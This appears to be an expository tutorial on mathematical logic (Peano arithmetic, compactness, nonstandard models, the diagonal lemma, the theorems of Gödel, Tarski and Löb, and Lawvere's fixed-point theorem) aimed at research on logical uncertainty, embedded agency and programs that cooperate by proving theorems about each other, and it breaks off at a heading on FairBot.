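# Mathematical logic for research on logical uncertainty, self-reference and embedded agency

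## Theories, proofs and models: the ideas everything else uses

Mathematical logic is the study of formal languages, the proofs one can write in them, and the structures that make their sentences true or false. A small field of research on artificial agents uses its tools. Researchers in that field, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ask how an idealised agent should reason about mathematics, other agents and itself, and they aim to prove theorems more than to build working software. The logic a newcomer needs to follow and extend this work depends on its main topics, which are logical uncertainty, self-reference and embedded agency.

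Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed or proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an observer who knows a computer's program completely. The program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but the observer has not had time to do the same. The observer could settle the question by reasoning alone, without any new observation. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. By its laws, if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", so an observer who obeys the laws must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

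Self-reference arises when a reasoner reasons about its own program, or about the program of another reasoner that is reasoning about it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies a pair of short programs, an agent and its universe, each of which refers to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs about what the universe will return if the agent takes one action or the other, and the universe's output depends on which action the agent takes.

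An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it may have to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in mind and is not part of it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, fits only Alexei's situation. It considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares illustrates Emmy's difficulty with a few lines of code. A deterministic program, the universe, calls a function, the agent,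 which returns one of three actions. Since the agent will return exactly one of them, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it returned another.

### Languages, axioms and proofs

Research on logical uncertainty, self-reference and embedded agency needs exact definitions of a sentence and a proof, and first-order logic supplies both. A first-order language has a fixed stock of symbols. For arithmetic, it is enough to have 0, ′ ("the next number after"), +, × and =, together with variables, the connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). The numeral for 3 is 0′′′. "First-order" means that the variables stand for individual numbers, not sets of numbers. The formula ∃y (y + y = x) has a free variable, x, so whether it is true depends on the value of x. It is true exactly when x is even, so it defines the even numbers.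 Adding ∀x in front gives ∀x ∃y (y + y = x), which is a sentence because it has no free variables. It means that every natural number is even, which is false.

An axiom is a sentence that can be used without proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B). A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. For example, we can prove that one plus one is two in three lines from two of the usual axioms for addition, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where x′ is the number after x. The second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and substitution gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

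The definition has a condition that matters more than it seems to. In a formal system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Checking a proof then requires no understanding of it. A recent case makes the point rather starkly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written out in some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that independent experts had compiled the code within hours, at a time when nobody yet understood the proof's many steps. Lean's logic is richer than first-order logic, but the principle is the same. (The Riemann hypothesis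 was also a stock example of a sentence that mathematicians believed without proof, and *Logical Induction* opens with it.)

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its base is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. Q is enough for calculation and too weak for generalisation: it proves 0 + n = n for each particular numeral n, but it does not prove the single sentence ∀x (0 + x = x). PA adds induction:

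φ(0) ∧ ∀x [φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x)

This is a schema, a template that gives one axiom for every formula φ. A single axiom would have to begin "for every property", and a first-order language has no such quantifier. So PA has infinitely many axioms, though a machine can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger than PA. Its only special symbol is ∈, for membership, and it suffices for all ordinary mathematics. It represents natural numbers as sets: 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and so on. ZFC therefore contains a copy of PA, and it also proves arithmetical sentences that PA does not. This extra strength comes largely from the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite set. Without that axiom, ZFC has the same proof-theoretic strength as PA, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

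### Structures, models and truth

So far the symbols have had no meaning beyond the rules for manipulating them. A structure gives them meaning. It consists of a non-empty collection of objects and an interpretation of each symbol of the language in that collection, which together make every sentence of the language true or false. For example, ∃y (y + y = 0′) is false in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) but true in the rational numbers, where y can be one half. A model of a theory is a structure in which every axiom of the theory is true. The natural numbers are the standard model of PA. Model theory is the study of the relationship between theories and structures. *Beginning Mathematical Logic* (Smith 2022) places it among the core topics of mathematical logic.

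A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence. A theory is sound if it proves only sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness is stronger than consistency. Let G be a true sentence that PA does not prove (Gödel showed that such sentences exist), and suppose we add "not G" to PA as an axiom. The new theory is consistent, since if it proved a contradiction, PA would prove G. But it is unsound, since "not G" is false. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is complete, and so is the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. PA and ZFC are incomplete if they are consistent.

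Logicians use "complete" in a second sense, for first-order logic itself. By the completeness theorem, a sentence is provable from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. This was the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. It follows that every consistent theory has a model, and that a sentence PA neither proves nor refutes is true in some models of PA and false in others. Uncertainty about an undecided sentence can therefore take the form of uncertainty about which model one is in.

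By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. This follows from the completeness theorem. If a set has no model, some proof derives a contradiction from it, and that proof uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences have no model either. Haase's *Compactness for predicate logic* proves the theorem without completeness, by translating first-order sentences into propositional ones, which have no quantifiers.

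### A model of PA with infinite numbers

One might hope that PA's axioms describe the natural numbers and nothing else. Compactness destroys the hope in a few steps.

1. Add a new constant symbol, c, to the language of arithmetic.
2. Let T be the axioms of PA together with the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for every natural number.
3. Take any finite subset of T. It contains only finitely many of the new sentences, so some number k is the largest that they mention. The ordinary natural numbers, with c standing for k + 1, are a model of this subset. (If the subset contains none of the new sentences, c can stand for anything.)
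4. Every finite subset of T therefore has a model, and by compactness T has a model, M.
5. In M, the symbol c names an element greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Drop the symbol and keep the element. M is still a model of PA, and it is not the standard one.

Each finite subset in step 3 has an ordinary model with no infinite element. The infinite element appears only in M, which the theorem provides. Better axioms would not rule out nonstandard models. The University of Colorado's *Applications of Compactness* uses the same construction on true arithmetic, the set of all sentences true of the ordinary numbers, and gets a nonstandard model in which exactly those sentences are true.

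MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* describes what a nonstandard model of arithmetic looks like. It begins with a copy of the natural numbers. Every element a beyond them has a next element and a previous one, as do those neighbours, so a belongs to a copy of the positive and negative integers. The element 2a is larger than a + n for every natural number n, so it belongs to a separate copy. Half of a, a third of a, two thirds of a and every other positive fraction of a, rounded down if necessary, also belong to separate copies. In a countable nonstandard model, the copies of the integers are ordered like the rational numbers, with no first or last copy and always another between any two.

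Induction in PA does not rule out nonstandard elements, because it covers only properties that some formula expresses, and no formula of arithmetic defines exactly the standard elements of M. If one did, induction would make every element standard, since 0 is standard and the successor of a standard number is standard. Second-order logic, whose variables can also range over sets of numbers, excludes nonstandard models, and compactness fails for it. Whether changing the logic solves the problem is disputed. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the suspicion that this only replaces the doubt about what the number words mean with a doubt about what the new logical words mean.

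### What a machine can decide, list or guess

An agent is a program, so the limits of computation apply to it. A set of numbers is computable if some algorithm correctly answers, for every number, whether the number is in the set. A set is computably enumerable if some algorithm lists its members, in any order and perhaps for ever. (Older books write "recursive" and "recursively enumerable".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows that the two notions differ, using the set K of programs that halt on their own code number as input. An algorithm can list K by running all programs side by side, a few more steps each round, and writing down each one that halts. But K is not computable, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program not yet listed will ever be listed. Emil Post proved in 1944 that a set is computable exactly when one machine can list its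 members and another can list its non-members. Running both machines until a number appears on one of the lists settles whether that number is in the set.

Like K, the set of theorems of PA can be listed by a machine but not decided by one. To list the theorems, a machine can go through all finite strings of symbols, pick out those that are proofs, and print the last line of each. Every theorem eventually appears. But PA proves "program e halts on input n" exactly when the program does halt, so a method for deciding which sentences are theorems would also decide halting. Presburger arithmetic is decidable because it is complete. To decide a sentence, a machine can list the theorems until either the sentence or its negation appears.

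This argument presupposes that sentences of arithmetic can describe programs. They can. For every computable function f that always returns a value there is a formula γ(x, y) such that, whenever f(n) = m, PA proves

∀y (γ(n, y) ↔ y = m).

Logicians then say that PA represents f. Even Q represents every such function. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* that one can write down the sentence "f(3) > 4" without computing f(3), because writing it requires only the definition of f. A logically uncertain reasoner can therefore be uncertain about a specific sentence. Representability also rules out the most obvious model of this uncertainty, a coherent probability assignment, which obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) observe in *Inductive Coherence* that PA proves the output of every computation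 that terminates, so a coherent assignment leaves no doubt about the digit of π.

If a function f is representable in PA, then PA can prove the correct value of f(n) for each particular number n. It may still be unable to prove the single sentence "f returns a value for every input". That sentence is more complex than the sentences about particular values, and the arithmetical hierarchy measures the difference by counting alternations of quantifiers. In the table, A is a formula that a machine can check for any given numbers in finite time.

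| Level | Form | Example | What a search can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | ∃x A(x) | Program e halts on input 0 | Confirm it if it is true |
| Π1 | ∀x A(x) | Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | Refute it if it is false |
| Σ2 | ∃x ∀y A(x, y) | Program e halts on only finitely many inputs | In general, neither |
| Π2 | ∀x ∃y A(x, y) | Program e halts on every input | In general, neither |

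PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because a search that finds an example can be written out as a proof. A true Π1 sentence may be unprovable in PA, because checking its cases one by one never finishes and there may be no general argument in PA that covers them all.

Machines can answer some undecidable questions correctly in the limit, by guessing and revising. A set is limit-computable if a machine can, for any number, produce a sequence of guesses about whether the number is in the set that eventually settles on the right answer. There may be no computable way to tell when the guesses have settled. For the halting problem, the machine starts by guessing "no", runs the program one more step before each new guess, and switches to "yes" if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but even a million guesses of "no" don't guarantee that the program will never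 halt. The limit-computable sets are exactly those definable by both a Σ2 formula and a Π2 formula. They are also the sets a machine could compute with an oracle for K, a hypothetical device that answers any question about membership in K in one step. The last two examples in the table are not limit-computable. Logical induction, a method that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical sentences forever, gives beliefs that are computable on each day, but the beliefs it converges to are only limit-computable.

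### Arithmetic about proofs

Gödel numbering gives every formula, which is a string of symbols, a code number, so that PA, a theory about numbers, can express statements about formulas. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which we can code as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back. The details of the code don't matter as long as a machine can translate in both directions. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code number too.

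Programs also have code numbers. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, for every computable way of transforming programs, some program computes the same function as its transformed version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this theorem to derive a program that prints its own code. The same technique lets Demski and Garrabrant's agent and universe refer to each other's source code without a vicious circle.

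A machine can check proofs, so the relation "x is the code of a PA proof of the formula with code y" is computable, and some formula Prf(x, y) represents it in PA. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the numeral of φ's code. The provability predicate is ∃x Prf(x, y), and □φ is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝).

Much of the research depends on distinguishing "PA proves φ" from □φ. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, is a claim about PA made from outside it. □φ is a Σ1 sentence about numbers in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. In the standard model, □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because it can check the code of the actual proof. But if PA does not prove φ, it does not follow that PA proves ¬□φ. In fact, if PA is consistent, it proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it does not in general prove □φ → φ either.

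Nonstandard models make the gap easier to picture. If PA is consistent, then PA with the extra axiom □(0 = 0′) is also consistent, by the same theorem of Gödel's, so the completeness theorem gives the enlarged theory a model. Some element of that model satisfies Prf(x, ⌜0 = 0′⌝). This element must be one of the infinite elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and the other ordinary numbers, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it does not code a proof of 0 = 0′. The element therefore does not code an actual finite list of formulas.

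## Self-reference and its limits: the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb

A program can print its own source code without looking the code up anywhere. An instruction in English shows the trick:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the instruction. The text occurs in it once as a command and once, in quotation marks, as material to copy. The quoted part does not contain the whole instruction, so there is no infinite regress. The same trick takes two lines of Python, where %r marks the place for a quoted copy of the string s:

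```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program of this kind in every general-purpose programming language. For every computable transformation h of programs, there is a program e that computes the same function as h(e). Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives a proof in three steps.

1. For each program m, let s(m) be the program that runs m on m's own code and, if that run ends with an output p, goes on to run the program h(p) on the original input.
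2. The function s is computable, since a machine can write down s(m) without running it. So some program t computes s.
3. Let e be s(t). By step 1, e first runs t on t's own code. The output is s(t), which is e. So e goes on to run h(e).

If h(p) is the program that prints p and stops, then e prints its own code. With another choice of h, e can do something else with its code, such as search for proofs about it.

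### The diagonal lemma

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to their own codes in much the same way. By the diagonal lemma, for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Logicians call D a fixed point of A. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses substitution. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the formula we get when we take the formula with code n and replace its free variable with the numeral for m. The function sub is computable, so some formula S(x, y, z) represents it in PA.

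1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [S(x, x, y) ∧ A(y)]. Roughly, it means that if we substitute x into the formula with code x, the code of the result has property A.
2. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y [S(k, k, y) ∧ A(y)].
3. D is what we get by putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k. So sub(k, k) is the code of D, and PA proves ∀y [S(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝].
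4. PA therefore proves that D is equivalent to ∃y [y = ⌜D⌝ ∧ A(y)], which is just a long way of writing A(⌜D⌝).

The numeral for k serves the same purpose as the quotation marks. D contains the code of B(x), which is smaller than D's own code, and the substitution yields D's code.

The lemma gives only a provable equivalence between D and A(⌜D⌝). The two sentences have the same truth value but need not mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of D as a sentence that says it has property A.

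### Gödel's first theorem

If PA were complete, a machine could decide which sentences are its theorems, as with Presburger arithmetic, and could then solve the halting problem. So PA is incomplete, at least if it proves no false Σ1 sentences. Gödel's proof of his first incompleteness theorem also supplies a particular sentence that PA leaves undecided. It applies the diagonal lemma to the property of being unprovable, which gives a sentence G with

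PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose PA proves G. Then PA also proves □G, because PA can verify the proof. But from G and the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G, PA proves ¬□G, so PA is inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so ¬□G is true and therefore G is true.

Now suppose PA proves ¬G. Then it proves □G. If PA is consistent, there is no proof of G, so □G is a false Σ1 sentence. That is not yet a contradiction, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. To rule the case out, we have to assume that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, an assumption that logicians call 1-consistency. (Gödel himself used a somewhat stronger one, ω-consistency.)

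In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proved incompleteness assuming only plain consistency, by using a different sentence from Gödel's. Rosser's sentence R is provably equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

- Suppose PA proves R, and let n be the code of a proof. Then PA proves that some number below n codes a proof of ¬R. If PA is consistent, no such number exists, and PA can establish this by checking the numbers below n one at a time. So PA contradicts itself.
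- Suppose PA proves ¬R, and let n be the code of a proof. If PA is consistent, no number up to n codes a proof of R, and again PA can check this. So PA proves that any proof of R has a code larger than n, and that n codes a proof of ¬R. Together these imply R, and again PA contradicts itself.

The argument works for every consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Adding G or R to PA as a new axiom therefore still leaves the theory incomplete, because the enlarged theory has its own undecided sentence.

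### Truth is not definable in arithmetic

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, although a Σ1 formula defines provability in PA. Suppose some formula Tr(x) were true of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence L, a formal analogue of "this sentence is false", that is equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). Then L would be true exactly when L is not true, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula Tr(x) for which it proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of its language.

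Incompleteness follows at once, because the theorems of PA form a definable set and the truths of arithmetic do not. The two sets therefore differ, so if PA is sound, some truth is unprovable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first reached incompleteness this way in 1930. He then reworked the proof to avoid the notion of truth, which some philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted.

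Tarski's theorem also limits how a theory can express its own soundness. The natural wording is "every sentence that PA proves is true", but arithmetic has no formula for "true". What remains is a schema, with one instance for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ.

This is a reflection principle, and every instance of it is true if PA is sound. Löb's theorem determines which instances PA proves.

### Löb's theorem

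The proof needs only three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because PA can check any actual proof. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when we add one line. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and it is much harder to establish: the course text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the work at about a dozen tedious pages. (Some authors, including the Stanford Encyclopedia's, swap the labels D2 and D3.)

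D1 is a rule about theorems, and it's easy to confuse with the sentence φ → □φ. PA proves that sentence when φ is Σ1, but not in general. PA proves G → ¬□G, so if it also proved G → □G, it would prove ¬G.

Löb's theorem is that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. To prove it, we assume that PA proves □φ → φ and use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
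|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | Line 10 and D1 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Line 8 is the only place where the assumption enters. The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, so Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true", which arithmetic cannot express, with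 "provable", which it can. The step from "provable" back to φ is then no longer automatic, so the proof needs the assumption at line 8.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if PA proves φ, it also proves ψ → φ for any sentence ψ, including □φ. So PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. For example, let φ say that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only if it proves φ. Levine stresses in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that the hypothesis of Löb's theorem concerns what PA proves about itself. Our own belief that PA's theorems are true doesn't satisfy it.

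Löb's theorem answered Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability in PA is provable in PA. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence H, with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. PA therefore proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H, even though one might expect H, by analogy with G, to be undecided or to have no settled truth value.

PA also proves a version of the theorem about itself:

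PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Let λ be the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ. By D2, □λ implies □□(□φ → φ) → □□φ. Suppose □λ and □(□φ → φ). D3 gives □□(□φ → φ), so □□φ follows. Applying D2 to □(□φ → φ) gives □□φ → □φ, so □φ follows. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □λ → λ, and by Löb's theorem it proves λ. This internal version of Löb's theorem is the characteristic axiom of provability logic, the modal logic of □.

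### Gödel's second theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 0′. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. It is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the instance of the reflection schema for ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A proof in PA of PA's own consistency would have been poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem matters more because it limits what weak theories can prove about stronger ones. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so PA, which is weaker, does not prove ZFC's consistency either. David Hilbert had hoped to justify strong theories by proving their consistency in weak ones, and the theorem rules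 this out.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA, if consistent, never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and PA can prove this fact, so it proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ. The contrapositive is ¬□φ → ¬□⊥, so if PA proved ¬□φ for some φ, it would also prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency.

### A consistent theory that asserts inconsistency

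Let PA* be PA with the extra axiom □⊥, which expresses that PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA is consistent. Then the axiom is false, but PA* is still consistent. If PA* proved a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

PA* is consistent even though it includes PA and proves □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction. Deriving ⊥ from □⊥ would require the instance □⊥ → ⊥ of the reflection schema, which neither theory proves.

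Let M be a model of PA*. As we have seen, the "proof" of ⊥ in M is a nonstandard element. *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) looks at the axioms this "proof" uses, which are listed in a sequence coded by an element of M. If every item on the list were a standard number, the items would all lie below some standard bound, and the list would be a finite list of actual axioms of PA. But by a result of Andrzej Mostowski, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite sets of axioms, so no contradiction could follow from that list in M. The list must therefore contain nonstandard items. In M these satisfy the formula for "x is an axiom of PA", but they are not axioms of PA, or even formulas, since they would be infinitely long.

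The contradiction in M has no finite text, so nobody could read it and find the faulty step. M is a legitimate structure in which every axiom of PA is true, but the words "proof" and "axiom" have different extensions in M than in the standard model.

Several facts about M are useful to remember:

- □φ is true in M for every sentence φ, because PA proves □⊥ → □φ. In particular □⊥ → ⊥ is false in M.
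- Consider a program that searches for a PA proof of ⊥ and halts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program runs for ever. But the sentence "the program halts" is true in M, with a nonstandard number of steps.
- PA* proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence, although it is consistent. So Gödel's extra assumption in the first theorem did real work, and Rosser needed a new sentence to do without it.

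When PA fails to prove that a search for proofs will find nothing, the reason is usually that this claim is false in the model M. PA's axioms hold in M too, so everything PA proves is true in M.

### What the theorems leave possible

These theorems allow everything a system proves about itself to be true. If PA is sound, then PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ and every instance of □φ → φ are true, and everything PA proves about its own proofs is true. The theorems restrict only which of these truths PA proves.

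PA proves much about itself, including D2 and D3, the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, and the second incompleteness theorem in the form "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove that PA is consistent".

Any sentence that one theory leaves undecided is provable in another, if only by taking it as an axiom, so the theorems do not show that some truths are unprovable absolutely. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen also proved this in 1936, using a principle of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. Both proofs use principles that PA lacks, so whether they should reassure someone who doubts PA is a separate question.

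A theory that has the consistency of PA as an axiom proves that PA is consistent, but does not prove its own consistency. The diagonal lemma lets us instead write down a self-referential theory T, whose axioms are those of PA together with "T is consistent". T proves its own consistency in one line, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent.

### How weak can the derivability conditions be?

The second theorem depends on how one expresses provability, not only on which sentences are provable. Rosser's method suggests another predicate, under which φ is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable and Rosser-provable. But PA proves that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable, because ¬⊥ has a proof and PA proves that no smaller number codes a proof of ⊥. So PA proves its own "consistency" in this sense, and Rosser's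 predicate must violate D2 or D3.

Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, shows that D2 is more than the theorem needs. Two weaker conditions can replace it:

- **E.** If PA ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, then PA ⊢ □φ ↔ □ψ.
- **C.** PA ⊢ (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ).

The proof starts by applying E to the Gödel sentence, which gives □G ↔ □¬□G. D3 gives □G → □□G. By C, □G then implies □(□G ∧ ¬□G), which is equivalent to □⊥ by E. So PA proves □G → □⊥. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, hence G, hence □G, and would be inconsistent. Kurahashi also shows that E, C and D3 together are strictly weaker than D2 and D3, so this result improves on the usual theorem.

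E cannot simply be dropped. According to *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026), a provability predicate due to Mostowski satisfies C and D3, yet the theory proves ¬□⊥ for it. D3 can be weakened further. Kurahashi replaces it with a condition such as □□φ → □□□φ, which adds boxes only to formulas that already begin with a few. Together with D2, this is enough for Löb's theorem, but not in general for the internal version, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

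The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2 and D3, but these conditions do not define provability, since they also hold of predicates that have nothing to do with proof. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) gives the example x = x, which every number satisfies. The refinements change nothing about PA's ordinary provability predicate, which satisfies all three conditions, but they matter to anyone trying to avoid Löb's theorem with an unusual notion of proof, because they show how much of the ordinary notion such a design would have to give up.

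### The common pattern

The constructions of e, D, G, L and ψ all apply something to its own code. In 1969 William Lawvere isolated this pattern in a theorem of category theory. Yanofsky restates the theorem using ordinary sets and functions.

Let T and Y be sets, and let f be a function that takes two elements of T and returns an element of Y. Say that an element t of T represents a function g from T to Y if g(s) = f(s, t) for every s in T. The theorem states that if every function from T to Y has a representative, then every function α from Y to Y has a fixed point, meaning a y in Y with α(y) = y.

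For the proof, define g(s) = α(f(s, s)). By assumption some t represents g, so g(t) = f(t, t). By definition g(t) is also α(f(t, t)), so f(t, t) is a fixed point of α.

Read backwards, the theorem is a limit: if some α has no fixed point, then some function g has no representative. Georg Cantor's theorem that no list contains every set of natural numbers is the standard instance. Take any list S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Let T be the natural numbers and Y the set {0, 1}, and let f(n, m) be 1 if n is in Sₘ and 0 if it is not. Let α swap 0 and 1, so that it has no fixed point. The function g(n) = α(f(n, n)) then describes the set

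{n : n is not in Sₙ}.

Suppose S₀ is the set of even numbers, S₁ the odd numbers, S₂ the primes and S₃ the empty set. Then 0, 1 and 2 are not in the new set, because 0 is even, 1 is odd and 2 is prime. But 3 is in it, because 3 is not in the empty set. For every n, exactly one of Sₙ and the new set contains n, so the new set is nowhere on the list.

Read forwards, the theorem produces fixed points, but only when we restrict the functions. If Y is a plain set with two or more elements, some α has no fixed point, so the assumption of the theorem fails. The proof, however, needs a representative only for the single function g. For the diagonal lemma, let T be the formulas with one free variable and Y the sentences, let f(F, H) be H(⌜F⌝), and let α turn a sentence P into A(⌜P⌝). The formula B(x) from the proof of the lemma represents g, up to provable equivalence, and f(B, B) is the sentence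 D. (Yanofsky treats provably equivalent formulas as identical. This needs care, since A(⌜P⌝) and A(⌜Q⌝) can differ in truth value when P and Q are equivalent, but the calculation works for the formulas themselves.)

For Tarski's theorem, A(x) is ¬Tr(x), and the fixed point is the contradictory L. For the recursion theorem, T is the set of programs, and α turns the function that program p computes into the one that h(p) computes. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* reports Lawvere's view that his theorem "demystified" the theorems of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from simple algebra.

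Research on agents also uses topological fixed-point theorems, such as Brouwer's and Kakutani's. *Fixed Point Discussion* distinguishes these theorems, which show that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it, from diagonal arguments, which construct one explicitly by applying an expression to its own code.

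## Programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting. Two players who meet only once and follow this reasoning both defect and get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

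The reasoning fails when the players are programs that receive each other's source code before they choose, because each can then react to how the other would choose. In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. By the recursion theorem, a program can have its own code available for this comparison. Two copies cooperate, and Moshe Tennenholtz observed in 2004 that neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the remaining copy would then defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it also defects against any program whose code differs from its own, even by a single space.

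A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues instead have the programs search for proofs about each other's behavior.

### FairBot

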